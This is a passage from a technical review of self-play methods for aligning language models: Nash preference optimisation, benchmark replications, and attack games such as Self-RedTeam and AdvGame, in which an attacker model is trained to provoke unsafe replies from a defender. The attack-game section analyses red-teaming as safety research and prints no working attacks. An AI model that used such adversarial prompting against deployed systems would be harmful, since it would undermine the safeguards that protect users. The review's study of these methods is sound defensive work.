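The last policy can move away from the equilibrium even though, with suitably small steps, the average of the policies approaches it. If the equilibrium gives every answer some probability, as in the example, then the equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against any rival. The update rule then implies that one round changes the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ by $\log Z_t-\eta/2$, which is never negative and is positive unless every answer the policy gives has the same win rate. A uniform policy starts at a divergence of 0.0872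 from the equilibrium, and one exact round with $\eta=1$ raises the divergence to 0.0883. Every later round increases it further.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim for the same update but avoid the normaliser. They define the reward of an answer as its win rate against the current policy, $r_t(x,y)=P(y\succ\pi_t|x)$, and then take two answers to the same prompt. The target is $\sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1)-r_t(x,y_2)\big)$. For the prediction, let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under $\pi_t$. The model's prediction is then

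$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[\,s(y_1)-s(y_2)\,]\big).$$

Training uses a cross-entropy loss to move the prediction towards the target. The parameter $\eta$ weights a KL penalty, so a larger value means a smaller step, whereas in SPPO it means a larger one. For a uniform policy in the example, A's reward is 0.533 and B's is 0.433, so the target is $\sigma(0.1)\approx0.525$, a slight preference for A. The normaliser cancels because it is the same for both answers. The two answers can come from any source, including a stronger model.

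As with SPPO, the average of the policies converges to the equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update beats its predecessor, with a win rate of at least one half plus $\eta$ times the divergence between the two. They call this monotonic improvement, but the property is weaker than it sounds, because the model that cycles from A to C to B and back to A also beats its predecessor every time. Another theorem bounds the error from training on finite data, assuming that the model can represent the ideal update. The bound is only useful if the training answers cover those the updated policy would give.

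The practical version departs from the theory in several ways. The model writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-4 adds one of its own, and GPT-4 also judges them. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss on pairs with a clear winner. DPO treats the winner as certain, which means a target of 1, but in the exact algorithm the target can't exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards and discard close pairs to reduce the mismatch, then keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and concluded that the practical procedure does not inherit the theory's guarantees. Training on GPT-4's answers is also a form of distillation, so gains from this version don't come purely from self-play.

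### Guarantees for the final policy

Researchers later looked for algorithms whose last policy converges. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* attributes the difficulty to the problem's max-min structure, which calls for conservative updates. Nash-MD keeps its updates conservative by using a fixed reference policy, but this shifts the equilibrium.

*COMAL* (2024) removes that shift by repeatedly updating the reference. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The divergence from an equilibrium of the original game never increases from one reference to the next, and the successive policies converge to such an equilibrium. In the three-answer example with $\tau=0.1$, the first solution cuts the divergence from 0.087 to 0.042. Each step requires solving a whole game, and in practice another self-play algorithm solves it only approximately.

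Another approach is the *extragradient* method, in which the learner takes a trial step, measures each answer's win rate against the trial policy, then goes back and takes the real step using those measurements. The ordinary update raised the uniform policy's divergence to 0.0883, but an extragradient update would lower it to 0.0861. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for the KL-penalised game at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof is for tabular policies, and each update requires two rounds of comparisons.

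Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that optimistic multiplicative weights, a relative of the extragradient method, has linear last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the original game after an initial phase. The proof assumes that some equilibrium has full support, meaning that it gives every possible answer a positive probability. This holds for A, B and C, but it is implausible for all strings of tokens, because every answer would have to tie with the equilibrium policy, and a sensible judge would prefer the policy's answers to gibberish. The theorem is easier to apply to a short list of plausible answers.

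A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this more realistic case. It proves that a simple self-play policy gradient converges in the last iterate with high probability, but its analysis also reveals a possible instability. Like COMAL, it proposes solving a series of easier games, each tied to a nearby policy, as a remedy.

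These results mostly take the preference model as given. A learner that has to collect comparisons as it trains also needs to sample answers to which it assigns low probability, or it may never collect the comparisons that show people prefer them. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds exploration for this reason. Its guarantee has no term that grows exponentially with the KL-regularisation parameter, and the method does not require a separate preference model or solving the full game at each step.

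### What an unbeaten policy is worth

An equilibrium policy is unbeaten according to the judge that defined the game. Suppose the judge prefers a confident false answer to a hedged true one 60% of the time. If those are the only two candidates and there is no penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the false answer. Better optimisation can't fix this, because the policy is already optimal. Similarly, safety affects the equilibrium only to the extent that the judge's preferences reflect it.

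Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, bound how much a preference model's errors can affect the equilibrium computed from it. Without changing the language model's weights, their method samples a set of answers, has an imperfect preference model compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium among them. Measured by the population's true preferences, the duality gap of the result is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs of the base model's answers. $C$ measures how thinly the base model covers the possible answers, and equals one divided by the probability of the rarest answer.

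With three equally likely answers and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.45, so some rival might still win 72.5% of the time. With seven equally likely answers, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, so it rules nothing out. Hosseini and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on $\varepsilon C$ by more than a constant factor in the worst cases. The gap may be much smaller in typical cases, but even an accurate judge doesn't ensure an equilibrium that is hard to beat when people do the judging.

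Even when the judge represents the population's preferences correctly, the equilibrium can give a minority's preferred answer zero probability. If 51% of people prefer X and 49% prefer Y, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always plays X. How strongly the 49% object makes no difference, because the judge records only which answer each person prefers. A KL penalty would keep some probability on Y, but it would also do so in ordinary reward maximisation.

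Munos and colleagues reply that the equilibrium can represent diverse preferences better than a reward model does. They imagine three types of people in nearly equal numbers, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model scores answer 1 highest, and a policy that maximises reward always gives that answer. If the first type is slightly more common, the policy always gives answer 2. In both cases, the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly as the population does.

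This advantage depends on the cycle. When one answer beats every other, however narrowly, the equilibrium gives only that answer, as with X and Y. Even with a cycle, the policy doesn't match answers to people, so someone of the first type would still get answer 1 about a third of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier work that connects the Nash policy with *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that picks a winner at random from a mixture that no other mixture beats in a majority vote. Anyone who thinks majority comparisons are a fair way to choose between answers therefore has a good reason to want the equilibrium. The game doesn't put any answers off limits, so excluding certain answers regardless of what the majority prefers would require a separate constraint.

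## Theory of attack games and of games with shared interests

Another way to rule out unsafe answers is to reward an opponent for provoking them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Self-RedTeam, a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The paper proves that the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game.

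### The safety theorem

The attacker writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender writes a reply $y_D$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,].$$

The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero. It assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. The proof takes four steps:

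1. A defender that refuses everything scores zero against any attacker.
2. The equilibrium defender can't gain by switching to that policy, so its average score must already be at least zero.
3. The attacker could switch to sending any single prompt every time. No switch helps it at equilibrium, so no prompt brings the score below the equilibrium average.
4. Every prompt therefore scores at least zero.

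Because of step 3, the result covers prompts that the attacker never sends. If one of those prompts broke the defender, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

The theorem allows a useless defender that refuses every request. If some harmful request has no reply that scores above zero, an attacker that always sends it and a defender that refuses everything are at equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing strategy.

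The theorem also concerns averages, an objection raised in *MAGIC* (2026). A prompt's score is an average over the replies that the defender might give. If the equilibrium average is zero, the defender could answer a prompt that the attacker never sends with a safe reply worth 1 three-quarters of the time and an unsafe reply worth -1 the rest of the time. The average would be 0.5, which satisfies the theorem because it is above zero.

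*MAGIC* claims a guarantee for every reply in a game where the defender moves after reading the prompt. *DACE* (2026) uses the same game and calls the solution a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which requires a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If the defender can always refuse and score zero, its best reply to any prompt scores at least zero. But this equilibrium is harder to reach through training, because the defender is not trained on prompts that never appear.

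### How well the assumptions hold

Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that they describe an equilibrium but do not prove that training reaches one. A near-equilibrium would keep part of the guarantee. If each player could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the defender's average score would be at least $-\varepsilon$, and no prompt would score below $-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, and refusals as the only safe replies, the worst prompt could draw unsafe replies up to 10% of the time. But a developer can't measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing how well the best possible attack would do, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

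Training can also stall far from equilibrium. *DACE* describes two ways this happens: the attacker settles on a few high-reward kinds of attack, and the defender forgets how to resist earlier ones.

Step 3 requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites seed prompts under a KL penalty that keeps it near ordinary text. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) accept a similar limit in their attack game, AdvGame, by focusing on natural-language attacks and leaving other strings to separate filters. The theorem's game also ends after one reply, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who spreads a harmful request over a long conversation.

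The proof also assumes that each player can change its policy while the other's stays fixed, but in Self-RedTeam the two players share weights, so an update to one changes the other. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing weights can entangle the two objectives and may teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. They add that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This seems right if outside users can reproduce the attacker's instructions, since the theorem would then require the defender to refuse the same request that the attacker must fulfil.

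"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as safe, neither player has an incentive to expose the mistake, because the attacker earns nothing by provoking that reply and the defender loses nothing by giving it. If the reward model instead scores refusals of some prompt as unsafe, the proof fails because the defender can no longer guarantee itself a payoff of zero.

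### Refusal and the extra rewards

In the actual training game, a refusal doesn't always score zero. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $q$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses $q$ for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total.

| Defender's reply | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
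|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $h+q$ | $h-q$ |
| Harmless answer | $h-q$ | $h+q$ |
| Harmful answer | $-h-q$ | $-h+q$ |

If $h$ is larger than $q$, the proof still works, because refusals always score above zero and harmful answers always score below zero. If $q$ is larger, a defender that refuses everything loses points on benign prompts, and a harmful answer to a prompt labelled benign earns a positive score.

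Two further rewards break the zero-sum structure. Both players earn points for putting their reasoning and answer in the right format, and the attacker earns points for keeping the intent of the seed prompt. In an appendix, Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these rewards as constraints on which policies each player may use. The remaining payoff is zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. Training replaces the hard constraints with penalties, and they argue that the resulting error is bounded if the penalties are large enough. They don't calculate how large the penalties must be for Self-RedTeam, and they leave out the KL penalty and the optional supervised fine-tuning, which also pull the policy away from the zero-sum optimum.

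This argument has a gap. One of the constraints forbids the defender to refuse benign prompts, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. Replacing it with a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one harmlessly can repair the proof. This defender scores $h+q$ every time, the highest score in the table, so an equilibrium defender would have to do equally well on every prompt the attacker could send. The repaired theorem is stronger than the original, but it needs the much stronger assumption that the model can learn to tell harmful prompts from benign ones under every disguise. That is the skill the training is supposed to produce, whereas almost any model can learn to refuse everything.

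### An attack game that is not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues argue that attack games shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker wins when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so both players fail if the defender produces gibberish.

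They show that this game still has a unique equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every text separately and pays a KL penalty. The defender reads the prompt before replying, so its best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. Given the defender's best policy, the attacker also has a unique best policy.

A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily safe, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on every reply the reference model might give. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse, for a reward of 0, or to comply unsafely, for a reward of −1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the equilibrium defender complies about once in 22,000 replies. With a weight of 0.5, it complies 12% of the time.

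### Two equally good conventions

Attackers and defenders have mostly opposed goals, but players with a shared goal can also fail when they meet a new partner. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A model that trains with a copy of itself settles on one side, say left, and then scores 1 in every training game. But if half its future partners learned left and half learned right, it averages 0.5 with them. More self-play wouldn't reveal the problem, because the training score is already perfect.

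*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium consists of minimax strategies, which give each player its best worst case. A player can therefore use a strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another without lowering its expected payoff. This does not hold in the matching game, where left against left and right against right are both equilibria but left against right scores zero. Choosing at random guarantees an expected score of 0.5, which is the best guarantee available. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose at random, but they score half as much on average as they would under either convention.

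Suppose two players score 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 if their choices differ. Players trained separately may fail to match, but they could avoid this if there were a third option that scored 0.9 when both chose it. Self-play gives a model little incentive to choose that option, because it can score 1 with a copy of itself by always choosing the same side. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a game of this kind to explain *other-play*, a training method that treats interchangeable options as if their labels might have been swapped. Under other-play, choosing left or right has an expected score of 0.5, because the players match only half the time. The third option still scores 0.9 because it isn't interchangeable with any other.

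Language can help here because the labels have meaning. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that models writing programs for one small card game matched almost perfectly because they independently paired letters with numbers in alphabetical order. But such an order is fragile because translation can reverse it. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German.

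In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a light. Both players gain 10 if Bob guesses the animal and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can also give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which leaves her with 5. Signaling earns her 10 if she and Bob share a convention, but 0 on average if Bob is equally likely to read the signal either way. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it did well when it played with itself. In a game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, however, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog.

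Hayler and colleagues prompted these models without training them on the game, so self-play training didn't cause the mismatch. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy worsened the results. The share of games in which GPT-5.2, as Alice, removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and in the rest it turned the light on for either animal. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped, and models playing different partners then chose the safe 5.

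### Between conflict and cooperation

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a negotiation game whose type depends on one number. Two players divide some items. If the deal is worth $X$ to the first player and $Y$ to the second, the first receives $X+\lambda Y$ and the second $Y+\lambda X$. Both get zero if they fail to agree. For a deal worth 7 and 4:

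| $\lambda$ | Type of game | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperative | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | Mixed-motive | 7 | 4 |
| −1 | Zero-sum | 3 | −3 |

At $\lambda=-1$, the second player would do better to refuse the deal, as would whoever gets less in any uneven deal, so perfect players have nothing to gain by talking. The equilibrium guarantee is therefore strongest in the version where language is least useful. At $\lambda=0$, a player can guarantee itself only zero, by walking away, and equilibria range from no deal to deals that favour either side. Theory doesn't predict which of them self-play will find, or whether a human partner would accept it. Liao and colleagues still found that self-play brought gains with human partners in the cooperative and mixed-motive versions, despite the lack of a guarantee.

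### Self-play as a curriculum

In *Position* (2026), the slides for a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei Liu, Siya Qi, Yali Du and Yulan He, all of King's College London, question whether much of this training is self-play. On a slide headed "Not Real Self-Play", they claim that the training is not a zero-sum game, has no Nash equilibrium, and is more like a model running its own curriculum.

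*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) concerns systems in which a *proposer* sets tasks, a *solver* attempts them and a *verifier* scores the attempts. In Absolute Zero, for example, a model sets itself coding tasks and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Some systems reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds about half the time. In those systems, both roles gain when the solver's success rate on a type of task rises from 10% to 50%, but a further rise to 90% benefits the solver and reduces the proposer's reward.

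That is a mixed-motive game, so the first claim is right for these systems. Liu, Qi and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's algorithm on tasks that involve writing a program to fit given inputs and outputs. Over nine rounds, the proposer's reward rose from −0.78 to −0.33 and the solver's from −0.30 to −0.15. In a zero-sum game, both rewards couldn't have risen.

The second claim is too strong if taken literally. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly with random strategies, whether or not it is zero-sum. A game with fixed payoffs and a limit on the length of each text is finite. A more defensible claim is that an equilibrium here may be worthless. Suppose the proposer asks yes-or-no questions whose answers look random to the solver. The solver is right half the time and can't improve, and the proposer earns its maximum reward, so neither gains by switching even though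 the solver learns nothing.

The third claim describes these systems well, but according to the paper, a curriculum is not enough, because tasks can get harder without teaching anything new. On tasks that ask for an input that produces a given output, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94 over the nine rounds, but the researchers' estimate of how much a model could learn from the tasks fluctuated between about 49,000 and 183,000 bits without rising steadily. They acknowledge that this measure is new and not yet widely validated.

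The argument fits some of the methods in this report much better than others:

| Training game | Zero-sum? | Equilibrium | Curriculum argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and solver | No | Exists, but may be worthless | Fits |
| SPIN | No contest between two learners | Rests where the policy matches the data | Fits in part: old checkpoints supply the wrong answers |
| Self-RedTeam | Apart from the extra rewards | Safe under the theorem's assumptions | Fits in part: the attacker supplies the prompts |
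| AdvGame | No | Unique in the idealised game | Fits in part, for the same reason |
| Negotiation | Only at $\lambda=-1$ | Often several, of unequal value | Doesn't fit: the partner bargains and sets no tasks |
| Preference games | In effect | Exists, and some idealised methods converge to it | Doesn't fit |
| Taboo and Kuhn Poker | Yes | Exists | Doesn't fit |

In an attack game, the defender's ideal reply to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's policy, so the attacker matters mainly because it determines which prompts the defender trains on. A zero-sum reward can work here because the defender can acceptably refuse even the worst prompt. A solver of mathematics problems has no equivalent to refusal, so a proposer that earned a point each time the solver failed would do best by setting problems that nobody can solve.

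## Benchmark experiments with repeated rounds of fine-tuning

The convergence proofs for SPIN and the preference games assume ideal updates over many rounds. The experiments fine-tune a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters for three to six rounds and then test it on public benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six benchmarks with answer keys, including GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). Other benchmarks use a model as the judge. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with an opponent's, and GPT-4 Turbo is normally both judge and opponent.

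### SPIN's four rounds

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B already trained on UltraChat200k, and used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The table compares SPIN with another epoch of supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, both starting from the same model.

| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
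| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| Another supervised epoch | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

More than three-quarters of SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But the lower learning rate in the last two rounds and the much higher penalty coefficient in the final round would each shrink the gains too.

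The supervised run suggests that more exposure to the same answers doesn't explain the improvement. The DPO model used about 62,000 extra preference pairs rated by GPT-4, but SPIN overtook it in the second round without any new labels. By then SPIN had made two passes over 50,000 pairs and two more over 100,000, so the two models had different amounts of training. Running DPO on the GPT-4-rated pairs after SPIN's fourth round raised the average to 64.05.

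Chen and colleagues also trained for longer on the first round's answers. The score levelled off after about two epochs and never reached that of the second round. This is some evidence that generating fresh answers helps, although the second round also had twice as many pairs.

The sample outputs are less reassuring than the TruthfulQA score. One prompt was a question about how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. In the dataset's answer, the writer has no current data and advises the reader to check official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about recent data, but it then forecast growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region, citing a 2019 PwC report that may not exist.

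### Replications and repairs of SPIN

Rosset and colleagues reimplemented SPIN as a baseline for Direct Nash Optimization. They started from Orca-2.5, another fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the preferred responses. TruthfulQA rose from 48.9 to 60.1, much as it had for Chen and colleagues, but GSM8K fell from 63.5 to 44.8. Orca-2.5 was already far better at mathematics than zephyr-7b-sft-full, so SPIN's earlier gain on GSM8K may depend on a weak starting model. Despite the drop in GSM8K, the leaderboard average rose from 65.2 to 66.0.

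The name SPIN is sometimes used for a different method from the original. The *Recipe* in verl, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models, ranks the model's own answers with a reward and applies the DPO loss, so results from that code would not count as a replication of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Several newer methods try to fix SPIN's instability. In the *SPACE* tests, SPIN's benchmark average peaked and then fell. Wang, Sun and colleagues add the initial model's answers to the comparison. These still differ from the dataset's answers even when the newest model's answers have become almost as good as the dataset's, so some training signal remains. The team reports steadier training than with SPIN, and better results than supervised fine-tuning while using only a quarter of the annotated data.

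*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2026) extends this idea to a set of past checkpoints. In its method, TPAW, the current model plays against earlier checkpoints and also teams up with them. One set of weights adjusts how much each target answer counts, and another adjusts the influence of each team member. The model minimises the weighted sum of its losses against all the opponents. Like SPIN, TPAW starts from a supervised model and needs no further human labels.

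Li, Zhou and colleagues report that TPAW consistently beats earlier methods. Its average scores rise in every round, but only slightly after the first. For one base model, the average over six benchmarks rose from 57.27 after round one to 57.65 after round three, and the average over six other benchmarks rose from 13.87 to 14.82. For a second base model, these averages rose from 65.44 to 66.14 and from 19.18 to 20.75. A single benchmark accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the second group's average for both models. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance without repeated training runs.

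Training a model against earlier versions of itself keeps the loss from going flat, but the model may not learn anything from them, because it may have stopped making their mistakes long ago. *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* addresses a different weakness. As a model improves, its losing answers contain more good text, and SPIN lowers the probability of the good parts along with the bad. The paper's method, SWIFT, uses a stronger teacher model to weight each token. This seems sensible, but it gives up SPIN's main attraction, which was training without a stronger model.

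### SPPO and its small judge

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a third of them in each of three rounds. The model wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the answers, and training used the ones with the highest and lowest average scores. The researchers used GPT-4 only for evaluation.

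The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Model judges tend to give long answers higher scores, so the length-controlled rate uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. IPO is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss.

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
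| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% | 2,066 |

The Mistral runs used the same prompts and judge, so this is a fairer comparison of training losses than SPIN's comparison with DPO. However, another team's public model, trained with iterative DPO from the same starting point and with the same judge, reached 26.39%, about 2 points below SPPO.

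Scores on other tests changed much less. The Mistral model's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 65.74 to 66.75 over two rounds, then fell to 66.40. Wu and colleagues suggest that training towards preferences may reduce general ability.

A method can also score well on AlpacaEval without using a game. Tsai and colleagues cite a score of 44.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training with SimPO, which fits a fixed set of preference pairs. SPPO scored lower from the same starting model, though the two methods used different preference data.

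### Direct Nash Optimization's original result

Rosset and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Orca-2.5 for six rounds, with about 100,000 prompts in each. GPT-4 Turbo supplied answers and ratings during training and was also AlpacaEval's judge and opponent. The final model had a length-controlled win rate of 33%, which Rosset and colleagues described as a record for a model of this size. In their abstract, they report a gain of 26 points from 7%, but 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. Its length-controlled win rate was 10.76%, so the gain was about 22 points.

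The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.88 for the starting model to 6.97 for the final one, whereas two more epochs of supervised fine-tuning raised the starting model's score to 7.13. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. More prompts should reduce noise, but they don't show which benchmark measures the more useful kind of improvement.

In a smaller experiment, the initial model was trained in a single pass on all the preference pairs from three rounds, shuffled together. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.58%, against 22.59% for training in rounds, so training in rounds seems to have helped on that benchmark. The MT-Bench result was again the opposite, with 7.70 for the single pass and 7.48 for the rounds.

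### An independent test of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version of the method from its published description and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They published the study in 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, so the models are old.

In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt in a different third of UltraFeedback. GPT-4o added a sixth answer and rated all six from 0 to 6. The preferred answer in a training pair had to score at least 5 and, in most cases, at least 2 points more than the other answer. Each round also reused some pairs from earlier rounds. A full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

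The table shows the results for Llama, with GPT-4o as the judge. The older opponent is the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Model | Against GPT-4o, length-controlled | Against GPT-4o, raw | Against older GPT-4, length-controlled | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 61.44% | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 64.87% | 3,626 |
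| Round 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 3,786 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 33.73% | 35.47% | 50.86% | 2,417 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 37.02% | 37.58% | 66.40% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.40% | 39.94% | 55.23% | 1,873 |

Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.77% to 18.44%, so the original result carries over to other starting models, at least in direction. The baselines are weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the gain, because DPO and supervised fine-tuning learned from UltraFeedback's stored answers, many of them by weaker models from 2023, while Direct Nash Optimization had new answers and ratings from GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. With little tuning, both scored below the starting model, and the researchers draw no conclusions about either method.

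They then removed parts of the procedure one at a time, in a separate set of runs on Llama:

| Version | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins, as in SPIN | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
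| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

Each removal lowers the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 9 points, but three of the four barely change the raw win rate. The model trained with the full procedure also wrote the longest answers, so its advantage depends heavily on a length correction that nobody had validated for answers this long. The run in the last row started from a different checkpoint, so it is fairer to compare it with a matching run. It scored about 10 points lower than that run with length control and 3.5 points lower without, which is better evidence that reusing old pairs helps.

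Each figure comes from one training run. In another set of runs, which used separate code and capped the number of training steps, the standard rating margin of 2 points gave 37.72% instead of 43.90%. That gap is about as large as the effects in the table, so the ranking of the components could easily change if the runs were repeated.

None of these experiments isolates a benefit from the game theory. Wu and colleagues describe the practical algorithm as essentially iterative DPO. Without GPT-4o's answers, it scored 36.97%, almost the same as DPO on fixed pairs, although the two runs differed in data and training budget. Tsai and colleagues mention, but did not run, a control with one round of DPO on the first round's pairs and the same number of updates as the full procedure. They also did not test whether the method handles cyclic preferences better, which was the original argument for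 treating alignment as a game. The results support rating the model's own answers alongside a stronger model's, which would be just as useful if the method did not seek an equilibrium.

### Longer answers and shared tastes

In Rosset and colleagues' three-round run, the average answer grew from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after the next. They describe the spike as computation wasted on a spurious signal. The average answer from Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506. Between the second and third rounds, it grew by more than 2,000 characters, while the model's length-controlled win rate against the older GPT-4 fell from 38.67% to 38.20%.

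Length control reduces this problem but can't remove it. The regression estimates how an answer would have fared at a different length, and it has little data for this when nearly all the answers are much longer than the opponent's. Length control also doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences, such as a certain tone or layout. With the default judge and opponent, the length-controlled score has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. That correlation applies to public models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the judge's own ratings.

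This problem was acute for Tsai and colleagues, since GPT-4o supplied answers, rated the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the opponents. They cite other researchers' estimate of how much a judge favours models trained on related data. The average bias score was about 24% when the judge had generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data only belonged to the same family. These figures come from other settings, so subtracting them from the win rates here would not reliably correct for the bias.

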